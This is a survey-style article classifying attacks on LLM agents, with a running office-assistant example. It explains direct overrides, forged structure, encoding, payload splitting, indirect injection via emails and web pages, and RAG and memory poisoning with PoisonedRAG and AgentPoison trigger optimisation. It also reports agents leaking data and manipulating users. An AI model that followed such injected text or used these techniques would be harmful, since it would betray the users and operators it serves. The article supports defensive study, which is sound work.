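# Adversarial attacks on LLM agents, classified by where they enter and when they take effect

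## How agents read their inputs, and three ways to sort attacks on them

An LLM agent is a large language model that a program runs in a loop. The model plans, calls a tool such as a web search or an email client, reads the result, and repeats this until it has an answer for the user. Adversarial attacks on agents try to change what they do by controlling some of the text they read or, more rarely, some of the model's training data. Most of these attacks are called prompt injection, a term from 2022. A misled agent can do more harm than a misled chatbot because it can act through its tools, for example by sending an email to the wrong person. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of published attacks, lists working exploits against commercial products, including one that took data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot without a click from the victim.

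The same example illustrates all the attacks that follow. An employee has an LLM assistant that reads her email, searches the company's document store, keeps notes in a memory between sessions, and can send mail. An attacker wants it to send a confidential report to an outside address. In most versions, the attacker has no access to the company's systems and can only write content that the assistant may later read.

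### One turn of the loop

Suppose the employee asks the assistant to summarise this week's emails from a supplier and check the prices against the contract. Before the model gets her request, the program around it, called the harness, builds a much longer text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) documents how OpenAI's coding agent Codex does this, and the same design would need few changes for an office assistant. The text starts with a system message from the model's provider, descriptions of the available tools and the developer's standing instructions. Then come notes about the working environment and, last, the user's message. An assistant with a memory also adds stored notes that look relevant.

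The provider's server converts all of this into tokens, integers that each stand for a word or part of one, and the model generates new tokens in reply. These form either a message to the user or a request for a tool call, in this case a search of the inbox. The harness, not the model, runs the search. It then appends the emails to the end of the text and sends the whole text back to the model. The model may then request the contract, and the harness appends the contract too. Bolin notes that a single turn can include hundreds of tool calls. The turn ends when the model writes to the user instead of requesting another call. If the employee asks a follow-up question, the harness sends the model the whole exchange so far, followed by her new message.

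Everything the model reads before a given step is its context. In Codex each old context is an exact prefix of the next one, which saves computation. It also means that nothing leaves until the text outgrows a limit and the harness swaps in something shorter. Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTSYS*, write the rule as

$$c_k = c_{k-1} \oplus \tau_k$$

where $c_k$ is the context after round $k$, $\tau_k$ is the record of that round (the model's choice, the tool call, the result), and $\oplus$ means appending. An email with attack text in it that arrives in round 1 is therefore in front of the model again in rounds 2, 3 and 4.

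Wen and colleagues measured how the success of an attack depends on when its text arrives. They used an agent with no defences on AgentDojo, a suite of simulated tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work. In four-round runs, attack text succeeded 60.5% of the time when it arrived in the first round, 15.4% in the second, 5.9% in the third and 0% in the fourth. They attribute the difference to repeated exposure. That is plausible, but early text also has more of the task left to influence. And if they counted rounds on the attacked runs, the final zero is nearly true by definition, because an agent that obeyed text in its last result would have needed another round to do so.

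### Authority ranks as a learned habit

Providers tell their models whose text to obey. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave, fixed rules from OpenAI come first, then system messages, developer messages, user messages, and guidelines that context can override. Tool outputs, quoted text and file attachments have no authority, and the model should treat any instruction inside them as information. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for an August 2026 revision list no change to this ordering. Anthropic names the parties its model Claude should help: Anthropic itself, the operators who build on its models, and end users. Damianakis and Psounis merged several vendors' documents into one ranking, which puts web pages, retrieved documents and automatically extracted memories in the bottom tier. The vendors disagree about how much weight to give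 the assistant's own earlier messages.

Under these rules, a line in a stranger's email asking for the confidential report ranks below everything else the assistant has read. But the ranking deliberately allows exceptions, because users often want the model to follow instructions in outside text. A programmer who asks a coding agent for a new feature expects it to follow the project's README file. An employee who writes "do what Maria asks in her email" gives authority to Maria, and perhaps also to whoever wrote the message that Maria forwarded. OpenAI leaves such cases to the model's judgement of relevance, risk and the trustworthiness of the source, so even a model that followed the rules perfectly would sometimes have to guess.

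Models do not perfectly follow the ranking of instructions by authority, and OpenAI acknowledges in the *Model Spec* that its production models do not yet fully reflect the document. The labels that mark a passage as system, user or tool text are tokens in the same sequence as the passage itself. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes telling the model to prioritize higher-authority instructions, but this is only another instruction. Training can make following the ranking a strong habit, but nothing in the sequence itself stops the model from acting on a command from the wrong source.

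Older technologies had the same problem, and engineers found fixes. Telephone networks once carried their control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller could whistle commands into the phone. *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) recounts how a redesign in the 1980s solved this by moving the signals to a separate channel. Databases suffered from SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can now prevent it with parameterised queries, which specify in advance what is command and what is data.

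Language models have no internal separation between data and instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that the model only predicts the next token. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a privileged program that an unprivileged outsider tricks into acting on their behalf. Engineers can fix the classical kind, but he thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix the problem in language models.

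In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether training had given four models the reliable boundary that their architecture lacks. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role labels and trained a probe, a simple classifier, to identify the label from the model's internal activations. Because the words were the same under every label, the probe could learn only the label's effect. They then applied the probe to user messages from real conversations that they had relabelled as tool output. It gave "user" a probability of 76 to 88%, depending on the model, and "tool" never more than 20%. Internally, these models represent text that sounds like a user as user text, even when it is labelled as tool output.

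Ye and colleagues hid a fixed command to leak a file in web pages that an agent had to summarise, and varied only the framing around the command. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack worked 2% of the time where the probe rated the command least user-like and 70% where it rated the command most user-like. The framings could also have affected success for other reasons, so this result alone doesn't establish the cause. A second experiment, in which the attack text imitated the model's own private reasoning, gives stronger evidence. When the researchers reworded the text to remove the imitation but keep the argument, success fell from 61% to 10%. The probed models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and whether larger ones distinguish better between sources of text is an open question.

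Recognizing an attack does not seem to be enough to resist it either. *AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that agents can often identify an injection when asked, but still act on it in the middle of a task.

### What counts as prompt injection

Damianakis and Psounis write the context as

$$C = \langle s, u, d \rangle$$

with $s$ the system prompt (the developer's instructions included), $u$ the user's message and $d$ the data segments: retrieved documents, tool outputs, web pages, memory contents, messages from other agents. The model ought to follow $s$ and $u$ and treat $d$ purely as material to work on. A prompt injection puts attacker-written text $x$ into $u$, which makes it direct, or into one of the segments of $d$, which makes it indirect. In both cases the attacker builds $x$ so that the model takes it for a high-authority instruction and produces a response $R$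 that breaks the rules in $s$ or departs from what the user meant. Given a yes-or-no judge of whether $R$ achieves the attacker's objective $O$, the attacker is after

$$\sup_{x} \Pr[\text{Judge}(R, O) = \text{true}]$$

or in words, the text with the best chance of working. It is a chance because the model samples its output and may respond differently each time.

The supremum in that formula describes the worst case, whereas published figures usually report an average. An attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the agent did what the attacker wanted, averaged over the texts the testers happened to try. By Damianakis and Psounis's count, only about 2% of the distinct submissions to two public attack competitions achieved their objective, but an attacker who can keep trying needs only one that works. A defender also can't list the bad strings in advance, since a vocabulary of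 100,000 tokens allows $10^{250}$ different texts of fifty tokens.

The split between direct and indirect looks clean in symbols and is less so in an inbox. One case in the *Model Spec* has a user paste in an article about productivity and ask for a summary, without noticing a planted last line that tells the assistant to search her email and forward what it finds. The attack text sits in $u$, yet the user is innocent and the attacker has never touched the assistant. It makes more sense to count this as indirect, because the useful distinction is whether the attacker and the user are the same person. (OpenAI wants the assistant to write the summary, point out the odd line, and send nothing unless the user confirms.)

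People often use "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" interchangeably, but Willison (2024), who had popularised the first term, objected to this. He defines jailbreaking as trying to subvert the safety filters built into the model itself, for instance to get weapon-making advice. Prompt injection attacks an application through untrusted text that the application joins to a trusted prompt. *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces his test, under which there is no injection unless someone has joined trusted and untrusted text. Getting a shop's support bot to recommend a competitor is an injection, although the model's safety training doesn't prohibit it. The same applies to the office assistant that mails out the report, since sending a report is an ordinary act and is harmful here because of who asked for it.

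The two categories overlap, and researchers separate them differently. Damianakis and Psounis call an attack an injection only if there is a trusted instruction for it to override, so a harmful request to a model without one is never an injection, however clever the wording. Ye and colleagues count a harmful chat request as an injection when it imitates a higher-ranked role. Injection success rates based on these two definitions can therefore measure different things.

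### Where, when and what

The formal definition covers attacks in which the model wrongly treats text as an instruction, but some attacks on agents need no instruction. A planted document can give a false price, and a long run of friendly messages can shift what an assistant treats as normal. Other attacks never pass through $s$, $u$ or $d$, because the attacker tampered with the model's training. Asking three plainer questions about each attack makes them all easier to compare. Published schemes classify attacks in other ways, such as by their wording or the damage they do.

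One way to sort attacks is by the channel, or injection surface, through which the attacker's content enters. The channel determines who can attack. Anyone can send the employee an email, but far fewer people can edit the document store, and fewer still can alter the model's weights.

*When does the effect appear?* The clock starts when the content reaches the context or the model, however long ago the attacker planted it. There are four temporal patterns:

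- Immediate: the assistant reads a malicious email and sends the report at its next step.
- Delayed within a session: it reads the email while sorting the inbox, and the report goes out an hour later, when the employee asks for something else to be mailed.
- Delayed across sessions: the text finds its way into the assistant's memory and takes effect the following week, when the email itself is no longer in the context.
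- Gradual: over many exchanges the assistant comes to treat the outside address as a colleague's, and no single message accounts for the change.

The longer an attack takes to take effect, the further back an investigator has to look for its source. A check that compares each action with the latest input can catch an attack that takes effect immediately, but is unlikely to catch one that takes effect long after it enters.

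Attacks can be sorted by what they change, which may be an answer, an action, the agent's goal, its stored beliefs, or the standards by which it judges what is acceptable. Wen and colleagues divide attacks on actions into manipulation of control flow, where the agent calls a tool it had no reason to call, and manipulation of data flow, where it calls the right tool with the wrong inputs. Ying and colleagues give an example of the second kind that fits the office assistant. The user asks it to send a message, and it calls the email tool as it should but sends the message to someone else. A monitor that checked only which tools the assistant used would not detect this attack.

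The six families of attack fall out as follows.

| Family | Where it enters | When it takes effect | What it mainly changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | The user's message | Usually at once | An answer or an action |
| Retrieval poisoning | Web pages, emails or documents that a search selects | Usually at once, on retrieval | An answer or an action |
| Tool-output manipulation | A tool's results or its description | At once or later in the session | An action or its inputs |
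| Dormant triggers | Persistent memory or model weights | When a set condition occurs, often sessions later | An action or stored beliefs |
| Trajectory steering | A series of messages or tool results | Later in the session | One specific harmful action |
| Semantic drift | Any channel, repeatedly | Gradually | Goals, beliefs or standards |

The families overlap because some are named for the channel an attack uses and others for its timing or method. If an assistant finds an attacker's email in a search, copies it into memory and acts on it the next Monday, the attack is both retrieval poisoning, because the email came in through a search, and a dormant trigger, because it took effect later.

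## Direct prompt injection, from 2022

Direct prompt injection, in which the user is the attacker, came to public attention in September 2022 through products built on GPT-3, an OpenAI model that continued whatever text it received. A developer could make a translation service by pasting the customer's text after a one-sentence request for a French translation. The data scientist Riley Goodside showed on Twitter that if the customer's text told GPT-3 to disregard the request and write a taunt, it wrote the taunt. Within a day, *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) had named the attack "prompt injection", after SQL injection. The company Preamble had already reported the problem privately to OpenAI in May 2022 as "command injection", according to *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026).

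The first public target was remoteli.io, a recruitment startup's Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work. Users made it recite its instructions and, in one case, threaten to overthrow the president if he did not support remote work. The Decoder reported at the time that the trick needed no programming knowledge and was easy to copy.

People proposed fixes within days, and others broke them almost as fast. Goodside added a warning that the text might contain tricks, but GPT-3 still wrote the taunt. He then put the customer's text inside quotation marks in a fixed format, and Brian Mastenbrook got round this by faking the end of the quotation. Others suggested using a second AI prompt to detect attacks, but Marco Buono showed that an attacker could also use the text to instruct the detector to report no attack. Four days after naming the problem, Willison wrote in *I don’t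 know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection.

In *Ignore Previous Prompt*, Perez and Ribeiro (2022) tested such attacks systematically that November and split them by aim. Goal hijacking makes the model output text of the attacker's choosing instead of doing its task, and prompt leaking makes it reveal the developer's instructions. They tested 35 application prompts from OpenAI's examples page. Goal hijacking succeeded 58.6% of the time against the newest GPT-3 version they tried and 13.8% against the weakest, probably because a model that is better at following instructions is also better at following the attacker's. Adding a row of ten separator characters before the attack raised success from 43.6% to 58.6%. Prompt leaking worked 2.9% of the time when they asked the model to print its instructions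 and 23.6% when they asked it to spell-check them.

### Why an override can work, and the forms it takes

Later systems put the developer's instructions in a separate system message, so the model could distinguish them from the user's text. But *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) argues that models often gave both the same priority. A user's message is also harder to guard against than a web page, because the model is supposed to follow the user's instructions most of the time. A car sales bot, for example, should switch to Spanish if a customer asks, but refuse an order to sell a car for a dollar. The model has to judge whether each request fits the developer's purpose, and attackers try to make it judge wrongly.

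The bluntest method is a plain override, in which the attacker tells the model that its earlier instructions no longer apply, or that it is now a character without rules. A subtler method is forged structure, in which the attacker imitates the formatting that separates speakers, so that part of the user's message appears to come from another speaker. *Goal Hijacking Attack on Large Language Models via Pseudo-Conversation Injection* (2024) describes a version in which the attacker adds a fabricated reply after the original request, so that the request looks finished and the model moves on to the attacker's new one.

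Persuasion leaves the instructions alone and supplies a reason to break them, such as an emergency, flattery, a threat or a fictional setting. Encoding hides the request in another notation, for example Base64, which writes data as a string of letters and digits. The model can often decode it, while a filter looking for suspicious words sees none. Payload splitting spreads a request over several messages or fragments that each look harmless, and relies on the model to put them together. (It hides one request, unlike sustained pressure from a user over many turns, which tries to change what the model will accept.)

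Damianakis and Psounis merged twenty public datasets into a collection of 444,498 attack instructions and labelled thousands of them by how they were constructed. Most of the labelled attacks combined several techniques, though the techniques relied on only a few basic mechanisms.

### A contest to break the wording

In 2023 many developers still relied on carefully worded prompts to prevent injection. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) tested this defence with a public contest that offered $37,500 in prizes and drew more than 2,800 people from over 50 countries. Each of its ten challenges was a realistic application prompt with a slot for the contestant's text. Contestants chose GPT-3, ChatGPT or the open model FLAN-T5-XXL as their target, and had to make it output an exact phrase or reveal a hidden key. The exact phrase allowed automatic scoring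 and represented the exact command an attacker would need to trigger a tool.

The organisers had followed what they took to be best practice and thought their prompts were robust. Contestants solved nine of the ten challenges within days, but nobody solved the tenth, which accepted only emoji. In the contest's playground, 7.7% of the 560,161 prompts people tried worked, compared with 83.2% of the 41,596 they submitted for scoring. The playground figure better reflects how often a single try succeeded, because people mostly submitted prompts they had already seen work.

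Some of the solutions would have been hard to anticipate. One challenge inserted a backslash before every character of the input, which split English words into letters, so contestants wrote in Chinese, where a single character can represent a whole word. The output had to match a target phrase exactly, but ChatGPT tended to add sentences after it. One team padded its input with thousands of tokens so that the model had room for only a few more. Schulhoff and colleagues catalogued 29 techniques and concluded that defences based on prompt wording "do not work". The models they tested dated from 2022 and early 2023 and lacked the training that was introduced later.

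### Training models to rank instructions

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI built the defence into the model rather than the prompt. They used two kinds of training example to train it to follow lower-ranked instructions that fit the higher-ranked ones and to ignore, or if necessary refuse, those that conflict with them.

For instructions that fit with higher-ranked ones, "The Instruction Hierarchy" splits a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into pieces and places them at different ranks, some in the system message and some in the user's. It then trains the model to answer as if the whole request had come from the top rank. For instructions that conflict with higher-ranked ones, it trains the model to answer as if it had never seen them. For instance, when a developer asks for a translation and the user's text contains a command, the model should translate the command. Other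 models generated many of the requests and attacks used in training.

Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples and compared it with a copy that had the same training without them. Robustness improved on every main test, by up to 63%. It also improved by more than 30% on jailbreaks, which they had deliberately left out of the training data. Merely describing the ranking in the system message helped much less. The fine-tuned model did refuse some harmless requests that looked like attacks. The researchers thought more data would fix this, but they expected their models to remain vulnerable to powerful attacks. OpenAI shipped the method in GPT-4o mini in 2024, and the security researcher Johann soon bypassed it in *Breaking Instruction Hierarchy in OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini*.

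OpenAI has since refined the training with a new dataset, introduced in *IH-Challenge* (2026). The paper reports that training on it reduced GPT-5-Mini's unsafe behaviour from 6.6% to 0.7% when the system prompt included a safety policy. In OpenAI's own results, the model's score on conflicts between developer and user instructions rose from 83% to 95%. Its score on conflicts between system and developer instructions stayed at 86%, and its rating for general response quality dropped from 0.46 to 0.40.

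A less obvious drawback, according to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), is that a model trained to trust privileged labels gives more influence to any text that carries one. A program that mislabels a passage can therefore do more harm than before, and an attacker who forges a label gains more.

### Surface cues in trained defences

A model that rejects attacks may have learned whose instructions to follow, or only what the attacks in its training data looked like. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (January 2026), Li, Yu and colleagues tried to distinguish these possibilities using only harmless inputs. They applied two published defences, StruQ and SecAlign, to two open models, Llama 3 and Mistral. Both defences train a model to obey the instruction part of its input and not the data part. They then put two unrelated exam questions in one prompt.

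On MMLU, a set of questions from 57 subjects, Llama 3 defended with StruQ refused the first question 6% of the time and the second 90%. Mistral defended with SecAlign refused the first 1.1% of the time and the second 89.6%. The undefended models refused the second question 4% of the time or less. Since both questions were harmless, the defended models were reacting to position. The second question came late in the input, where attacks in the training data usually appear.

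This is strong evidence about those two defences but weaker evidence about the instruction hierarchy, which Li and colleagues did not test. Wallace and colleagues describe StruQ as training a model to ignore all instructions in the user's input, so ignoring an extra task at the end is close to what the training rewards. Their own method, the instruction hierarchy, includes examples of user instructions that the model should follow. But their model refused harmless messages that resembled jailbreaks, which suggests that it had learned some surface cues too.

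Li and colleagues also report that a single word common in attacks can raise refusals of harmless prompts by up to 50%, but their detailed results support a narrower claim. The largest jumps came from separate filters that screen text before the model reads it. Lakera's filter rejected 9.1% of ordinary harmless prompts and 58.5% of harmless prompts containing such words. The two sets contained different prompts, however, and when the researchers removed the words from the second set, the filter still rejected 47.7%, so the words themselves accounted for about 11 points. Removing them lowered the rejection rate of ProtectAI's filter by 30 points. Among the trained models, Llama 3 with SecAlign had the largest rise between the two sets, about 16 points, and Mistral with SecAlign had none.

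### Which attacks get past filters

Filters also let attacks through, and *AttackEval* (Wang, 2026) compared which kinds they miss. Wang wrote 25 prompts for each of ten attack types, aimed at an imaginary assistant that may only answer questions about email. Wang then ran the prompts through increasingly strict filters. The weakest looked for phrases typical of attacks, and the strictest also checked for odd formatting, manipulative language and requests unrelated to email.

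| Form | Type in *AttackEval* | Passed the phrase filter | Passed the strictest filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain override | Direct command | 36% | 24% |
| Plain override | New persona | 68% | 12% |
| Forged structure | Command wrapped in code or data | 24% | 16% |
| Forged structure | False "task complete" signal | 52% | 32% |
| Persuasion | Distress or urgency | 56% | 44% |
| Persuasion | Flattery or reward | 64% | 48% |
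| Persuasion | Threats | 48% | 32% |
| Persuasion | Fiction | 64% | 28% |
| Encoding | Encoded text | 84% | 76% |
| Payload splitting | Split request | 64% | 52% |

The ordering is plausible, because encoded text contains no suspicious words and a message from a distressed person looks much like an ordinary message. But Wang simulated the assistant with rules, and no language model read these prompts. An attack counted as successful if the filter let it pass, so every attack scores 100% without a filter. A real model might fail to decode the encoded request, or decode it and refuse.

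The study's most striking figure, 97.6% for encoding combined with emotional appeal, is not a measurement at all. Wang calculated it as

$$P_A + P_B - P_A P_B + \epsilon_{AB}$$

where $P_A$ and $P_B$ are the pass rates of the two attacks alone and $\epsilon_{AB}$ is an assumed bonus for combining them. With 0.76 and 0.44 the first three terms give about 0.87, and the bonus supplies the other 0.11. Even the 0.87 depends on the two attacks getting past the filter independently, which nobody tested.

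### When the user attacks an agent

An agent may have permissions that its user lacks, and an override can let the user exploit them. Since the attacker is the user, the victim is someone else. Suppose the office assistant's developer has forbidden it to mail confidential reports outside the company, and the employee types an override that makes it send one to her at home. The victim is her employer, which operates the assistant. The outside attacker can't do this without an account or a place where the assistant treats strangers as users.

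*LivePI* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on the agent OpenClaw, includes harmful instructions that one member of a group chat addresses to the agent. These instructions succeeded with every model tested, even when the attacker's account was not allowed to message the agent privately. The benchmark classifies this as indirect injection, but it is a borderline case because the attacker is one of the agent's users and the victims are the other users.

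A user's malicious instructions can also harm third parties. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (November 2026) tested coding agents that control robots. No model refused a task or asked for confirmation, even when the user told it to write a prohibited slogan. With high reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra reached an unsafe outcome in every case of malicious use. Cases where no developer's rule forbade the request are misuse rather than injection.

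An attack typed into the user's message usually takes effect immediately, on a single answer or action, though a split payload does nothing until its last piece arrives.

### Direct injection in 2026

The best models now resist most ordinary overrides. In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) gave 32 model configurations 499 tests in which a user's request conflicted with the system message. On average, the models kept to the system message 84.6% of the time. GPT 5.4 did so 98.3% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 93.1%, and both now have successors. Firmer wording, which failed publicly in 2022 and 2023, now helps. On a matched set of tests, adding an instruction to disregard override attempts, along with related clauses, raised average compliance with the system message from 78.3% to 93.2%. However, the users' requests followed fixed templates, and nobody revised them to beat the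 firmer wording, as HackAPrompt's contestants would have.

The weakest results concern tools. Models followed limits on how they could use a tool 91.5% of the time, but followed a ban on using any tools only 53.2% of the time. If that carries over to the office assistant, it would follow a rule to mail only colleagues more reliably than a ban on using its tools at all.

*OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, a TechRepublic article, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones in OpenAI's August 2026 tests. The attacks came from GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to search for weaknesses. In StakeBench, a June 2026 benchmark that Rijo describes, direct injection succeeded more often than indirect injection. Across 3,168 trials on two web agents, the direct attacks succeeded more than 79% of the time and the indirect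 ones between 42% and 68%. The agents and attacks differed, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other. One possible explanation is that OpenAI measured attempts to override a higher-ranked instruction, whereas a web agent with no rule against a request will often carry it out.

Prompt leaking also persists. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Within about a day, someone had posted what he said was its full system prompt, according to AlphaSignal AI's *Claude Fable 5 Prompt Leak Is a User Manual for Long-Running Agents*. That matters less than it would have in 2022, when startups treated their prompts as trade secrets. Anthropic itself publishes the main part of Fable 5's system prompt. A leak does more damage when the prompt contains a password or a customer's details.

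## Poisoned web pages, emails and document stores, from 2023

In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) described indirect prompt injection, in which an outsider writes the attack text and leaves it where someone else's application will read it. Until early 2023, people who studied prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Companies were then connecting language models to search engines, email and office documents, which suddenly gave the models a lot of outside text to read. An attacker no longer needed an account and could reach an office assistant by emailing the employee who used it.

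### Ways in and aims

Greshake and colleagues list four methods of delivery. In passive delivery, the attacker leaves text on a web page, in a social media post or in a code repository and waits for a search to find it. In active delivery, the attacker sends the text, usually by email. User-driven delivery tricks the user into pasting the text in, for instance by hiding an instruction in a passage that people copy from a website. The fourth, hidden delivery, is a disguise that works with any of the other three. The attacker encodes the text, puts it in an image, or plants a short instruction that makes the model fetch a longer one.

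They also sorted attacks by aim, borrowing from older lists of computer threats. All six aims apply to the office assistant.

| Aim | What the assistant might do |
|---|---|
| Information gathering | Send the confidential report to an outside address |
| Fraud | Recommend a fake login page to the employee |
| Intrusion | Fetch new orders from the attacker's server before each task |
| Malware | Forward the attack text to everyone in the address book |
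| Manipulated content | Summarise a supplier's email wrongly, or leave it out |
| Availability | Garble its own searches so that the results are useless |

To test these, Greshake and colleagues built a mock assistant on OpenAI models, including GPT-4. It could search, read and send email, look up contacts and keep notes. One planted email made it send the same attack text to its contacts, as a computer worm would. They also tested Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page open in the Edge browser. They hid instructions in pages on their own machines. In one session, Bing Chat got a user who was posing as a journalist to give a name, then put that name in a link. The hidden text had set the goal but had not suggested how to persuade the user. Bing Chat ended conversations when a user typed a known jailbreak, but accepted the same kind of text from a web page.

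These demonstrations, mostly on prepared content, showed that the attack was possible but did not measure how often it works. Instructions planted in code comments could influence GitHub Copilot, which completes programmers' code, but they worked much less well inside larger projects. The researchers did not know how Copilot chose which pieces of code to show its model.

### How a search decides what the model reads

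An email in the employee's inbox can affect the assistant only if the assistant reads it, and for any one request it reads only a few of the thousands of texts available. Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) to choose which ones.

1. The system splits its documents into short passages.
2. An encoder, which is a small neural network, turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers. Its training places texts on similar subjects close together.
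3. When a query arrives, an encoder turns that into a vector too.
4. The system compares the query with every passage and gives each one a similarity score.
5. It copies the $k$ passages with the highest scores into the context, and the model writes its answer from them.

For a query $Q$ and a passage $T_i$, the score is

$$S(Q, T_i) = \text{Sim}(f_Q(Q), f_T(T_i))$$

where $f_Q$ and $f_T$ are the encoders for queries and passages, and Sim is a measure of closeness such as the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The score depends only on the wording of the two texts. A passage gains nothing by being true or by coming from a colleague.

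In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) derived two conditions for a planted passage $P$ to make the model give a chosen false answer $R$. The retrieval condition is that $P$ ranks among the top $k$ passages for the target query. The generation condition is that the model answers $R$ when $P$ is the only passage it has. The generation condition is stricter than necessary, since a passage could also work in combination with others, but meeting it makes success likely when $P$ appears among unpoisoned passages.

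Suppose the employee asks which address the auditors use, so that she can mail them the report, and the assistant reads the two highest-scoring passages. Each vector in this invented example has two numbers, while a real one has hundreds. The query's vector is (0.80, 0.60). All the vectors have length one, so the cosine of two vectors is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers. For the last row of the table, that is 0.80 × 0.96 + 0.60 × 0.28 = 0.94.

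| Passage | Vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Contact sheet with the auditors' real address | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.96 |
| Timetable for the audit | (1.00, 0.00) | 0.80 |
| Canteen menu | (−0.60, 0.80) | 0.00 |
| Planted: a false address | (0.96, −0.28) | 0.60 |
| Planted: a copy of the question | (0.80, 0.60) | 1.00 |
| Planted: the question followed by the false address | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.94 |

If the attacker plants only the false address, it ranks third and does not reach the model. A bare copy of the question ranks first but contains nothing misleading. A passage that joins the question and the false address ranks second and pushes out the timetable, so the model has to choose between a real address and a false one. An attacker who could get two such passages above 0.96 would push out the contact sheet as well.

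### PoisonedRAG and the number of passages

Zou and colleagues built their attack from the same two parts. They had a language model write a short passage supporting a false answer, then put the target question in front of it. This required no access to the stored documents, the encoder or the model that would answer. They tested the attack on 100 factual questions from each of three public collections, each with a store of 2.7 to 8.8 million passages, and planted five passages per question. With Google's PaLM 2 writing the answers, the system gave the attacker's answer 97%, 99% and 91% of the time on the three collections. Before the attack, it had answered 70% to 83% of the questions correctly.

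Simpler attacks on the first collection show that both conditions matter. Copies of the question alone came up in every search but produced the false answer only 3% of the time. Text optimised to force the answer, but not to be retrieved, never came up and succeeded 2% of the time. The false passages without the question in front succeeded 69% of the time, because some of them already resembled the question. An explicit command to give the false answer, planted together with the question, succeeded 62% of the time.

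So a false statement worked better than a command, although the difference was small on the second collection (99% against 93%). PoisonedRAG's passages contain no instructions, so a filter that detects commands in documents would miss them.

The attacker planted only five passages among 2.7 million, but the system read just five passages per question, and on average 96% of those were the attacker's. This left the model almost no unpoisoned text to compare them with. The attack's success rate fell when Zou and colleagues made the system read more passages than they had planted. It was also lower, at 72%, 58% and 52% on the three collections, against an agent that could run several searches before answering, possibly because the agent wrote its own search queries, which would have matched the planted question less closely.

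The attacker also has to guess what people will ask, though not word for word. When GPT-4 rephrased the questions, the attack's success rate dropped only to 87%, 93% and 79%.

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) uses fewer passages than earlier attacks, just one per question, and reports better results on several datasets. If that holds generally, the attack no longer depends on displacing genuine passages from the retrieved results. The models that Zou and colleagues tested are now well out of date, so their percentages are best treated as historical results. A stronger model may be better at weighing conflicting passages, but it can't change the retriever's ranking unless it searches again.

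Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, reviewed 37 papers on injection attacks that had appeared by October 2025. Twenty studied indirect injection, yet most work in the field still assumed that the contents of a retrieval store could be trusted. Wang and colleagues class those contents as partially trusted. A company's own store may deserve more trust than the open web, but the office assistant's store presumably includes documents from suppliers and customers.

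### AgentPoison and the search for a trigger

PoisonedRAG works only for questions that the attacker has chosen in advance. Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) designed *AgentPoison* to find a trigger phrase that retrieves the poisoned entries whatever else the query contains. It targets agents that look up records of earlier tasks, each pairing a request with the action taken, and use them as examples. The attacker plants a few records whose requests contain the trigger phrase and whose actions are harmful.

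An ordinary phrase would make a poor trigger, because the rest of the query also affects where its vector lands. Chen and colleagues therefore had a program search for a phrase $x$ that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{uni}(x) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{cpt}(x)$$

with

$$\mathcal{L}_{uni}(x) = -\frac{1}{N|\mathcal{Q}|}\sum_{n}\sum_{q \in \mathcal{Q}} \lVert E(q \oplus x) - c_n \rVert$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{cpt}(x) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{Q}|}\sum_{q \in \mathcal{Q}} \lVert E(q \oplus x) - \bar{E}(x) \rVert$$

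Here $\mathcal{Q}$ is a sample of ordinary queries, $E(q \oplus x)$ is the vector of a query $q$ with the phrase $x$ added, $\bar{E}(x)$ is the average of these vectors over $\mathcal{Q}$, and $c_1, \dots, c_N$ are the centres of the clusters that ordinary queries form. The uniqueness loss $\mathcal{L}_{uni}$ falls as the vectors $E(q \oplus x)$ move away from those clusters. The compactness loss $\mathcal{L}_{cpt}$ falls as they move closer to one another, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two losses.

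The resulting phrase moves any query that contains it to one small, otherwise empty region of the vector space. The planted records contain the phrase too, so they lie in the same region and are the nearest matches. A query without the phrase lands among the ordinary records, and the agent behaves normally. The search also discards phrases that read unnaturally or fail to trigger the harmful action once the model has seen the planted examples.

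Chen and colleagues attacked three agents, planting 20 records among about 23,000 for a driving agent, 4 among 10,000 for a question-answering agent, and 2 among 700 for an agent that manages health records. They report that under 0.1% of the records were poisoned, which is correct for the first two agents, but the share for the health-records agent was nearly 0.3%. Accuracy on queries without the trigger fell by 0.74% on average.

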